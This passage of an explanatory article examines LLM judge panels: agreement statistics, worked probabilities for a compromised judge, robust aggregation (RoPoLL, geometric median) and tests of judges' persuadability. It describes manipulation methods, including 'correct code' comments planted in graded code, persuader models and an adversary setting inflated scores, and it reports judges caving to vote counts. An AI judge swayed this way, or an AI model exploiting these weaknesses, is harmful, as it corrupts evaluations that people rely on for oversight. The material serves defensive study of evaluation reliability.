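# Reliability of agreement among LLM judges when one member can be persuaded

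## Panels of model judges and what can go wrong with one member

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. The judge receives a task, an output and instructions, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a choice between two answers, or a decision to accept or reject. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write can't be checked by a simple program against an answer key. A panel is several judges that grade the same item, with a rule that combines their verdicts into one.

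How much trust a panel's agreement deserves depends on how the judges reached it. If three judges independently read a piece of code and find the same bug, there is probably a bug. But if one judge reads the code and the other two accept its verdict, the panel is only about as reliable as that one judge, and all three will be wrong whenever it is.

### From one judge to several

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and described its main forms: scoring a single answer, picking the better of two, and grading against a reference solution. Accepting or rejecting a claim is single-answer scoring with only two possible scores. Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4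 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the other judges were less consistent.

With only one judge, every such habit affects every score. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected to using GPT-4 alone because it was expensive and because judges tend to favour their own outputs. Their Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) had three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) grade independently, then combined their grades by vote or average. PoLL agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did on all three single-hop question-answering datasets, at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. On one of those datasets, though, Haiku alone was slightly closer to the human graders than the panel was.

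PoLL's models are long obsolete, but its design is still commonly used. *GPBam* (2026) uses three models from different developers to mark German law essays and takes the median as the grade. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has three frontier models vote on whether answers pass. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models for more than 10,000 diagnostic evaluations, which no expert panel had time to do.

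PoLL's judges cast blind votes, meaning that each gave its verdict before seeing any other judge's verdict or reasoning. A judge casts an exposed vote after seeing what the others decided or why. Some panels use exposed votes on purpose, in the hope that discussion will correct mistakes. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven judges vote blind on code, then vote again on the same code after seeing the six other verdicts and a short extract of each judge's reasoning. Agreement means different things in the two kinds of vote. Batra, Thukral and colleagues point out in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) that when three models agree after exposure, they may provide three separate pieces of evidence, or two may have copied the third's decision.

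The theoretical case for panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than chance and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake on an item does not make another's mistake on that item more likely. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches certainty.

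A persuadable judge is one whose verdict changes in response to argument, confidence or others' opinions that give no good reason for the change. One such judge can break both conditions, that each judge does better than chance and that judges err independently. If it abandons a correct verdict most times that somebody objects, it does worse than chance on the items that draw objections. If it adopts whatever a particular peer has decided, it repeats that peer's errors and the panel counts one opinion twice. Judges can also lack independence without any persuasion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

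### Four ways for a judge to go wrong

A panel of three judges might be asked to check a short Python function that should return the second-largest distinct value in a list. The function sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. It correctly returns 5 for 3, 5 and 8, but it also returns 5 for 3, 5 and 5, where the answer should be 3. The judges should therefore reject it, as anyone who runs the second test will see.

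The code being graded can itself persuade a judge. A judge that would reject a wrong function may accept it when a comment at the top reads "correct code". *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this comment on 200 wrong programs in each of five languages. In Python, GPT-4o recognised 63% of the wrong programs as wrong without the comment and 51% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 81% to 65%. Asking judges to write test cases before scoring did not fix the problem. These are old models, and their percentages should not be applied to current ones, but comments can still influence a judge because it has to read the item to grade it. Wrong answers can also mislead a judge without any flattering comment. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could misgrade elementary maths problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong answers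 it was grading misled it. In 20 trials it passed a wrong answer 14 times, but only 3 times when it had a reference solution to compare with.

Pressure can also come from outside the item being judged. A judge might reject the function, see that two peers accepted it, and switch. Shu records a case like this, in which a judge that had correctly caught a bug reversed its verdict, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The judge cited the votes but gave no argument about the code. A challenge from a user or another model can have the same effect. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a test in which a persuader model tries to change a judge's verdict over several turns while a third model records whether it has changed.

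Some judges make mistakes even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 study summarised in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware code. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The model that rejected 59% did worse than chance on correct code, so it fails Condorcet's first condition even without persuasion. Older judges often erred in the other direction. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common reason for accepting wrong code was that the judge had missed the bug, such as the absence of a null check that the task description had asked for.

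Some failures are technical, as when a judge returns malformed output and the software, unable to read the score, records a zero. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, measured how often this happened across 13 judges. The mean rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but it was 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. The effect of these zeros on the panel's result depends on whether the panel votes, averages or takes a median.

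Finally, one judge can persuade the others to change correct votes to wrong ones. Suppose two judges have rejected the function, and the third argues fluently and at length that "second-largest" ordinarily counts duplicates. Both then change their votes. The third judge caused the error, even though its own vote never changed. It may be following hostile instructions, or it may just be mistaken and articulate.

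A compromised judge is one whose vote no longer reflects its own assessment of the item, whether because of persuasion, malfunction or an adversary. A judge that honestly misreads the code is not compromised, because its vote still reflects its assessment, even though that assessment is bad.

Identifying which of these failures occurred matters because a repair for one may not fix another. Blind voting stops judges from influencing each other, but every judge still reads the comment at the top of the code. Removing comments does not help when a judge's output cannot be parsed. If one judge persuaded another to change its verdict, replacing only the judge that changed probably removes the wrong one.

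### Persuadable is not the same as persuasive

Evidence suggests that no single test can find both the judges that yield too easily and the judges that are dangerous to others. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, studied panels of three models that were solving problems, mostly in mathematics, rather than grading answers. They measured how often a model with a wrong answer adopted a peer's correct one. The rate ranged from 15% to 83% across nine pairings, and how much better the peer was at the task did not predict it. These results show that a model's readiness to change its answer depends largely on the model itself. A high rate is not a fault in itself, since panel members should adopt correct answers.

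Nilayam and colleagues instructed one panel member to defend a plausible wrong answer. When that member came from a model stronger at the task than the others, the share of correct answers that the others abandoned was about 10 percentage points higher on average than in a panel of identical models. When it came from a weaker model, the share was 0.4 points higher. On this evidence, the more capable member is the more worrying source of error, and it is also the one an operator is most likely to have put on the panel for its judgement.

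A model can be both persuasive and easy to persuade. Among the open models in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the best persuaders, Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, were also among the easiest to persuade, while DeepSeek-R1, which was very hard to persuade, was a middling persuader. A judge's persuadability can also vary with who is arguing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as legal decision-makers hearing arguments from model advocates, and found that all of them were persuadable to some extent, but how far depended on the advocates.

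Some evidence also suggests that models don't often argue one another into error. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulation of the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*, the models tended to deliver monologues rather than respond to one another, and they rarely revised their first impressions. If judges behave the same way, an articulate but mistaken judge would be less dangerous, but discussion would also be less useful, because a lone judge that is right would have more trouble persuading the others. Shu's dissenter, however, gave in to a vote count, so a judge can be swayed without an eloquent argument.

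### What agreement measures

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. For a larger panel, people usually average it over all pairs of judges. Unanimity is the share of items on which every judge gives the same verdict. Both are easy to calculate, but they make the panel look more reliable than it is, because judges that mostly say yes will mostly agree.

Two judges that each accept 90% of items at random, without reading the code, agree on 82% of items, because they both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Three such judges are unanimous on 73%.

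Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement that chance alone would give, based on how often each judge uses each verdict, the formula is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. The two random judges have p_o = p_e = 0.82, so their kappa is 0. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction to a whole panel.

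Correcting for chance agreement also matters with real judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on whether AI agents used their tools properly, the closest pair agreed on 89.4% of verdicts with a kappa of 0.606, and the most distant pair agreed on 70.4% with a kappa of 0.225. The second pair's raw agreement sounds respectable even though its kappa is low. Verbal labels for kappa don't help much, because a value just above 0.6 is "moderate" for Verga and colleagues and "substantial" in *AgentJudgeBench*.

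Kappa removes the agreement that comes from chance. It cannot remove the agreement that comes from making the same mistake. Suppose a panel checks 100 functions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, and compare three invented pairs of judges:

| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Kappa | Wrong functions that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 90% at random | 82% | 0 | about 16 of 20 |
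| Both fall for a "correct code" comment on ten wrong functions and get the rest right | 100% | 1 | 10 of 20 |
| Each misses two bugs, never the same two | 96% | 0.86 | 0 of 20 |

Choosing judges by how well they agree would select the wrong pair. The pair with perfect kappa lets half of the bad code through, while the pair with the lower kappa lets none through if both judges must accept it.

Something similar happens outside invented tables. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model clarify the grading instructions that a panel of five judges disagreed about most. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on a chance-corrected scale, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicting the results of A/B tests agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than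 with the actual results. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges chose between pairs of model responses containing advertising, or called a tie, and their majority verdict matched the human label only about half the time. Judges can even agree unanimously on a wrong verdict, which is called false consensus. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those.

Raw agreement, unanimity and kappa all compare judges with one another. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* reports high agreement among its three judges and rightly concludes only that the majority verdict is a stable measurement. A stable measurement can still be consistently wrong, so checking correctness requires a reference from outside the panel.

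For code, the natural reference is the result of running it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, counted a database query as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten separately generated databases, so that a lucky match on one would not pass. Tests still miss bugs on inputs that nobody tried. The faulty function, for example, passes on 3, 5 and 8. Where nothing can be run, an operator can make some items wrong on purpose, so that the right verdict is known beforehand. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this with corrupted factual claims. This method only shows whether judges miss the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

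The remaining option is human labels, which cost more and are imperfect, but even a modest number can reveal errors that go unnoticed when the judges agree. The three models in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* agreed so closely that using the mean or the median of their scores made no real difference. Only a comparison with 300 expert panel scores showed that the jury was consistently stricter than the doctors.

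## What one bad vote can do under voting, averaging and medians

The damage one compromised judge can do depends on the rule for combining verdicts. For a small panel, simple arithmetic gives the exact amount.

Suppose judges A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a function is correct. Each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority decides.

### Three judges, one of them bad

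When no judge has been compromised, all three are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of items. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%, multiplying by 3 because any of the three could be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of items, compared with 80% for a single judge.

All the judges are correct on 51.2% of items and all are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so they are unanimous on 52%. Their unanimous verdicts are right 51.2/52 = 98.5% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula. If K independent judges each have accuracy p and error rate q = 1 − p, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^K).

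On the remaining 48% of items, the vote splits two to one, and the majority is right on only 38.4/48 = 80% of them, because one vote on each side cancels out and leaves the evidence of a single judge. Such a panel disagrees on nearly half its items even when every judge is working properly, so disagreement alone doesn't show that something is wrong.

Now suppose something happens to C. Its vote only matters when A and B disagree, because otherwise they outvote it. A and B are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4%, and split on 32%. So if C is right on a share c of the items where they split, the panel's accuracy is

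0.64 + 0.32 × c

With c = 0.8 this gives the 89.6% above.

If C copies A, then C sides with A whenever A and B disagree. A is right in half of those disagreements, since A and B are equally accurate, so c = 0.5. The panel is then right 80% of the time, the same as A alone, because A always has a majority. The panel is unanimous whenever A and B agree, which is 68% of items, so agreement has risen by 16 points while accuracy has fallen by almost 10. You would not find the problem by testing C alone against an answer key, because C is still right 80% of the time.

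If persuasion lowers C's accuracy to 30% and C's errors stay independent of the others', the panel is right on 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 73.6% of items. If C is always wrong, c = 0 and the panel is right only on the 64% of items where A and B are both right.

Finally, suppose C is always wrong and also persuades each correct judge to switch to the wrong answer with probability 0.3. A and B each stay right on only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of items. The panel is right only when both of them are, which happens on 0.56 × 0.56 = 31.4% of items.

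| What happens to C | Majority right | Unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| It copies A | 80% | 68% | 94.1% |
| Its accuracy falls to 30% | 73.6% | 22% | 87.3% |
| It is always wrong | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| It is always wrong and turns each correct colleague with probability 0.3 | 31.4% | 19.4% | 0% |

The unanimity column is calculated the same way. When C is right 30% of the time, for example, all three judges are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 19.2% of items and all wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.8%.

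An operator who watches only the rate of agreement would notice a judge that fails on its own, because unanimity drops from 52% to 22% or 4%. Copying and persuasion raise unanimity instead. When the always-wrong judge starts winning arguments, unanimity rises from 4% to 19.4%, so the panel seems to be recovering even though its accuracy halves and every unanimous verdict is wrong.

The 0.3 is an assumption. In Shu's panel, 11.8% of verdicts changed after the judges first saw one another's votes, but those changes went in either direction and had various causes. The calculation also assumes that C's argument persuading A doesn't make it more or less likely to persuade B. If it persuades either both or neither, the panel is still right only 44.8% of the time (0.64 × 0.7).

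Adding judges helps a lot against a bad judge that only votes, but much less against one that also persuades the others. If one judge is always wrong and the others are each right 80% of the time, a panel of five is right 81.9% of the time and a panel of seven 90.1%. If the bad judge also has a 0.3 probability of persuading each correct judge to switch to the wrong answer, a panel of five is right 40.7% of the time and a panel of seven 46.2%. Above a probability of 0.375, each of the other judges is right less than half the time, and a large enough panel is almost certain to be wrong.

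Copying is the extreme case of correlated errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three models that predict share prices, includes a proof that the accuracy of a three-vote majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p, the accuracy of a single voter, as the correlation between the voters' errors rises from 0 to 1. For judges who are each 80% accurate, the majority's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 80%. Most of that fall occurs by a correlation of 0.5, where accuracy is 81.6% and 76% of votes are unanimous. The proof assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real judges are not, so it gives the direction of the effect but only a rough size. Some aggregation methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), estimate the dependence between judges and give redundant agreement less weight.

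### When replacing one ballot can change the majority

Replacing one ballot can change a majority verdict only when the vote is as close as possible, and the formula for C's influence is a special case of this rule.

A panel with an odd number of judges, k, accepts when at least (k + 1)/2 of them vote to accept. Replacing one ballot changes the number of accepting votes by at most 1, so it can change the verdict only by moving that number from (k − 1)/2 to (k + 1)/2 or back. In both cases, the two sides were one vote apart before the replacement. If the margin is three votes or more, no single replacement can change the verdict.

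When the margin is one, only the votes on the winning side are pivotal, because reversing any one of them changes the verdict. Shu uses this proof and credits the idea to John Banzhaf's 1965 work on voting power.

This limits what one isolated bad vote can do. In the worked example, C decides 32% of items. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, each of the three judges breaks a tie between the other two on a meaningful share of assertions. Shu's seven judges, voting blind, split by one vote on 98 of 600 programs (16%).

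A low percentage of close votes is only partly reassuring, because judges that share errors also produce few close votes. The close votes also tend to fall on the items where the panel is least accurate. Shu's panel was right on 65.3% of the close items and 85.5% of the others.

The share of close items also limits how much replacing a judge can help. The gain is that share multiplied by the difference between how often the new vote corrects a wrong verdict on close items and how often it overturns a right one. Shu replaced each judge in turn with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Accuracy on the close items rose by an average of 5.8 points (95% interval −1.1 to 12.6), or about one point over all 600 programs, but the sample was too small to rule out no gain.

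All of this assumes that the other ballots stay fixed. A judge that persuades other judges can change several ballots and overturn even a wide margin. For example, a six-to-one vote becomes three to four if the dissenter persuades three of the six.

### Averaging scores or taking the middle one

Many panels return scores instead of votes. Suppose three judges score an answer 7, 7 and 1 out of 10, and the pass mark is 6. The answer fails if the panel uses the mean, which is 5, but passes if it uses the median, which is 7.

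If the 1 came from a malfunction, the median is the better summary, because it would stay at 7 even if the 1 were a 0 or −1,000. But if the answer is the faulty second-largest function, and the 1 came from the only judge that tried a list with a repeated value, the median discards the only correct score on the panel. The scores are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

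The median's protection also depends on how closely the other judges agree. Given two honest scores, a third judge can put the median anywhere between them but not outside them. If both honest scores are 7, the median is 7 whatever the third judge does. If they are 2 and 9, the third judge can move the median by 7 points by changing its own score from 2 to 9, which moves the mean by only 2.3. So the median resists a lone outlier better than the mean does, but it is worse when the honest judges are far apart. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the median is the majority vote, and the third judge decides the result whenever the other two disagree.

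*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) uses five judges to score medical answers for harm, and states that two unreliable judges leave the result equal to the median of the three reliable ones. This is true if one of the two errs high and the other low, but it can fail if both err in the same direction. If three honest judges give 5, 7 and 8 and two bad ones both give 1, the median of all five is 5, not 7. The result is still within the range of honest scores, which is useful, but the bad judges have moved it to the bottom of that range.

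### RoPoLL and the geometric median

Acharya and colleagues worked this problem out in the most detail. Their method, RoPoLL, replaces only the averaging step in the panel that Verga and colleagues proposed. It is meant for judges that each return a list of scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

In this model, each judge sometimes fails. On any item, judge i gives an honest score with probability 1 − αᵢ, which may be noisy but is right on average. With probability αᵢ, the score comes from some other source, about which nothing is assumed. That source could produce a row of zeros after a parsing failure, top marks for everything, or a deliberate inversion of the truth. Statisticians call this Huber contamination, after Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. The model also requires that the average of the αᵢ be below one half and that the judges fail and err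 independently of one another.

Now take the mean of N judges' scores. If y is the true score and mᵢ is the average of judge i's corrupted scores, the expected result is

y + (1/N) × Σ αᵢ(mᵢ − y)

The second term is the bias. An adversary who controls one judge can produce a bias of exactly B by setting that judge's corrupted scores to y + N × B/αᵢ. The N cancels the 1/N from the averaging, so this works for any B and any number of judges. This is why Acharya and colleagues say that averaging has unbounded bias.

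The proposed replacement is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the judges' score lists. With only one attribute, it is the ordinary median. With several, it treats each judge's list as a whole, so the result can differ from taking a median for each attribute separately. Suppose three judges score three attributes, and each gives 10 to a different one and 0 to the other two. Separate medians give 0, 0, 0, which doesn't resemble any judge's scores because each judge gave one attribute a 10.

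Acharya and colleagues illustrate the geometric median's advantage with a less convincing example. The true scores on two attributes are 2.5 and 2.5, three honest judges give scores close to these, and a corrupted judge gives 0 and 5. The geometric median stays near the true scores, but so does a separate median on each attribute, because three of the four scores on each are near 2.5.

No general formula gives the geometric median of several attributes, so a program has to approach it in steps, by a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

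1. Start at the mean of the judges' scores.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops moving.

For scores of 7, 7 and 1, the starting point is 5. The distances are 2, 2 and 4, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the new estimate is 5.8. The next two estimates are 6.33 and 6.65, and later ones continue towards 7. At each step the outlier is further from the estimate and counts for less. The computation takes microseconds, far less time than running the judges.

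The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of judges whose corruption can push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, one judge is enough. For the geometric median, it takes half the panel, rounded up to a whole judge, and no rule whose result shifts along with the scores can do better. The geometric median is this robust because each judge pulls on it with the same strength, however far away its scores are. If a minority dragged the result far from the honest judges, the honest majority would all pull back in nearly the same direction and outweigh the minority.

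Three judges tolerate one corrupted member and five tolerate two, but because of rounding four tolerate only one, so a fourth judge adds no protection. If a share α of the judges may give any score and the rest are within r of the truth, the geometric median is within r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of the truth. For example, if two of three judges are within one point of the truth, the geometric median is within about 1.15 points of it.

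### What RoPoLL gained in tests

Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 open-weight judges, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human scores on five attributes, HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two responses, and UltraFeedback has GPT-4 scores on four attributes. They formed panels of three judges and replaced individual scores with corrupted ones at rates from 0% to 50%. They measured error against the reference scores as a root mean square, which gives large errors more weight.

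| Kind of corruption | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly worse: error 0.9% higher in the typical case, 6.4% at most |
| Random noise around the true score | Slightly worse |
| All zeros | Within 0.3 points |
| Scores inverted | Within 0.3 points |
| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score | Better at every rate from 10% up; error of 1.18 against about 1.45 on HelpSteer 2 at 30% |
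| Scores far outside the scale | Error of about 9.2 against about 4,951 on HelpSteer 2 at 40% |

Averaging therefore does as well or better in several of these conditions. When errors are noisy but unbiased, averaging cancels them, while a rule that discounts distant scores discards information.

The last result is the most striking, but it deserves the least weight. HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, so an error of 4,951 means that the software averaged in numbers no judge could legitimately give. Even the geometric median's error of 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale. The ordinary median, taken attribute by attribute, did about as well as the geometric median here.

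The random extremes are a fairer test. On this test, the geometric median cut the error by about 19% at no extra cost and also beat the ordinary median. The gain is useful, but at 0.27 points it is about the same size as the differences that Acharya and colleagues call small in the case of zeros. In their conference abstract, they report an improvement of one to three orders of magnitude on this kind of attack, which the 19% in the full paper does not support.

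The corruption rates are also high. The headline comparisons use 30%, far above most judges' natural rate of parsing failures. Persuasion could plausibly corrupt more scores than parsing failures do, but the experiment did not include any persuasion.

### How far the argument against averaging holds

When N judges score on a scale from 0 to K, changing one judge's score changes the mean by at most K/N. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge can move the mean by up to 3.3 points on a panel of three and by up to 1 point on a panel of ten. Shifts of this size can be more than enough to flip a verdict, but the maximum shift shrinks as the panel grows.

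The proof of unbounded bias avoids this limit because it restricts the true scores to the range from 0 to K but allows corrupted scores to be any number. Suppose an adversary controls one of three judges on 10% of items and wants a bias of 5 points. On those items, that judge would have to return scores 3 × 5/0.1 = 150 points above the truth. Out-of-range scores occur in practice, but the lowest that Acharya and colleagues recorded on HelpSteer 2 was −1. Rejecting scores outside the scale takes one line of code and removes the unbounded case. Likewise, software that drops unreadable outputs, or asks again, does not need a robust average to protect it from zeros.

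Averaging over more judges does not remove an error that they all make in the same direction. If every judge gives top marks to 20% of answers regardless of quality, an answer that deserves 4 out of 10 gets on average 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points too many, whether the panel has three judges or three hundred.

RoPoLL's formal guarantee is also weak for panels of the size people use. For N independent judges, the main theorem bounds the error with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β is a margin that must be below one half. With three judges, this guaranteed probability is less than 32%. Acharya and colleagues extend the theorem to correlated judges, but acknowledge that the probability it gives for their own three-judge panels is uninformative. The support for using the geometric median on a small panel therefore comes from its breakdown point and the experiments.

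Persuasion is a bigger problem because a judge that is persuaded to give a bad score counts toward the breakdown point just as the persuader does. Suppose the scores are 7, 7 and 1, and the judge that gave 1 persuades one colleague to do the same, so the scores become 7, 1 and 1. The median and the geometric median both fall from 7 to 1, while the mean falls from 5 to 3, so the robust rules move further than the mean they were meant to improve on. If that judge has an independent 30% chance of persuading each of its two colleagues, it will persuade at least one of them 51% of the time.

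The contamination model excludes this case because it assumes that judges fail independently. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and leave panels whose members discuss or debate as an open question, though they suspect that similar methods would help. That is doubtful if the method uses only the scores given after discussion, because the persuaded judges then look like the reliable majority and the judge that held out looks like the outlier. Combining the blind scores avoids this problem.

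### Median and mean in a working panel

The choice of rule makes a visible difference even when nobody has tampered with the scores. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated legal clients and write a memo on each case. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the results from 0 to 1, largely against checklists that legal experts had written. The panel takes the median of the three scores. If a judge comes from the same developer as the model being marked, it is excluded and the panel averages the other two scores, since two scores have no middle value.

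Zhang and colleagues recalculated 168,383 three-judge scores using the mean instead of the median. The scores changed by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on what the judges were scoring. For the two measures that call for the most professional judgement, whether the model asked the right questions and whether it addressed the right legal issues, about half of the scores changed by more than 0.05. The largest change was 0.333, which is the maximum possible for three scores between 0 and 1. It occurs when two judges give one extreme and the third gives the other.

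They prefer the median because scores of 1, 1 and 0 average to 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. This is a fair point for a yes-or-no checklist item, but a median of 1 hides the disagreement, so it makes sense that they also keep each judge's score. They compare the two rules without an outside reference, so they can show that the choice matters but not which rule is more accurate.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes human scores, but it combines one judge's answers to differently worded prompts rather than the answers of different judges. On three datasets, the average correlated with the human scores at 0.54 or 0.55, and the most common verdict at only 0.44 to 0.47. Taking the most common verdict ignores how far apart the other scores are, which loses useful information when the errors are mostly noise. A third rule accepted a verdict only if more than half of the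 answers agreed on it and otherwise discarded the item. It did better than both, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. An operator who has to return a verdict on every item would need another way to check the difficult ones that this rule discards.

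## Testing each judge alone for persuadability

A robust rule for combining verdicts limits the damage from a judge that votes badly, but it does little about a judge that drops good verdicts whenever somebody objects. An operator can test for this before the judge joins a panel by giving it items with known answers, challenging its verdicts and counting how many change.

Counting changed verdicts is not enough, because a judge that never changed a verdict would get a perfect score and never correct a mistake. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. The judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit does not affect the quality being judged, and must change when even a small edit does. The paper argues that earlier tests covered only the first condition.

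The same applies to objections. If a judge accepts the faulty second-largest function and somebody points out that the function returns 5 for the list 3, 5 and 5, the judge should change its verdict. If the judge has rejected the function and somebody objects without a good reason, it should keep its verdict. A test therefore has to score both cases, and an operator who forgets this can misread most of the published measures.

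### The test in four steps

1. Ask the judge for a verdict on an item.
2. Ask again with exactly the same prompt, in a new conversation.
3. Continue a copy of the first conversation with a neutral request to reconsider, which gives no argument and doesn't suggest that the verdict was wrong.
4. Continue another copy of the first conversation with a challenge that favours one of the possible verdicts.

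The item stays the same throughout, so it cannot be the reason a verdict changes. Each step's flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the first one. The flip rate on the exact repeat measures random variation. The flip rate on the neutral request also includes the effect of being asked twice, since a judge may treat any second question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Subtracting the neutral flip rate from the challenge flip rate leaves the effect of the challenge itself.

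Repeating the question without a challenge matters more for some current judges than for others. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent judges the same pairs of answers twice. On one of their two datasets, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts and GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8%. If both judges changed 12% of their verdicts after a challenge, the challenge would explain most of GPT-6.1 Sol's changes but only about a quarter of Claude Haiku 5.5's.

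Lukassen and colleagues subtract the repeat flip rate from the flip rate under an irrelevant cue and call the difference the excess. The excess can slightly understate the cue's effect, because a random change sometimes cancels a change that the cue caused. The subtraction altered their comparison of ordinary LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and almost never change a verdict by chance. The typical typed model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests on raw flip rates, but in only three on the excess.

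A persuasion rate is hard to interpret without a control. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had small open models choose between a true answer and a false one that another model defended. They counted every wrong choice as persuasion. The judges would have made some of those errors anyway, and the count does not distinguish them from errors caused by persuasion.

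### Which side the challenge should favour

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, ran all four steps on 100 pairs of responses from two public benchmarks. Their judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old. Each judge picked the better response in each pair, giving 200 verdicts. Only 2 of these changed on an exact repeat and none changed after a neutral request, so both judges would have seemed very reliable without further testing. After a challenge arguing for the rejected response, 49% of verdicts reversed. The most effective of the three kinds of challenge reversed 74%. The judges stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict, including those that later reversed.

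The 49% has two possible explanations, which this version of the test can't separate. The judges may have moved towards whichever response the challenge named, or the challenge may have made them doubt their verdicts and drop them regardless of which response it named. With only two responses and a challenge that always names the rejected one, both explanations predict the same reversals. The difference matters to an operator because an adversary could get a chosen verdict from a judge that follows the challenge, while a judge that simply drops its verdict when challenged is only unreliable.

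The solution is to choose which side the challenge favours at random, or by any other method that ignores the judge's first verdict. About half of the challenges will then agree with the judge. In those cases, a judge that follows the challenge keeps its verdict, while an unsettled judge still changes some of its verdicts.

In this counterbalanced version, 19.4% of verdicts changed. To measure the direction of the changes, Dutta and Moharir compared how often the judges ended on the named response after a challenge (49.4%) and after a neutral request (51.3%). There was no net movement towards the named response. These results imply that about 9 in every 100 verdicts moved towards the response the challenge favoured and about 11 in 100 moved away from it.

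That result is strange because it means the judges abandoned a verdict about as often when the challenge supported it as when the challenge opposed it. It also doesn't fit the first test. If the judges give way to 49% of opposing challenges, and about half of the challenges oppose their verdicts, then about 24 in every 100 verdicts should have moved towards the named response, rather than 9. Something besides the choice of side probably differed between the two runs. The 49% and the 19.4% are therefore both uncertain estimates, even for these two models, though both are far above the repeat and neutral rates.

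### How a high robustness score can hide reversals

Dutta and Moharir combine the two measurements into an Evaluation Robustness Score:

ERS = 1 − (α × PS + β × DS)

PS, persuasion susceptibility, is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. DS, directional steering, is the net movement towards the named response beyond what a neutral request produces, and it counts as zero if it is negative. The weights α and β add up to 1, and Dutta and Moharir set both to 0.5. For the counterbalanced test, the score is

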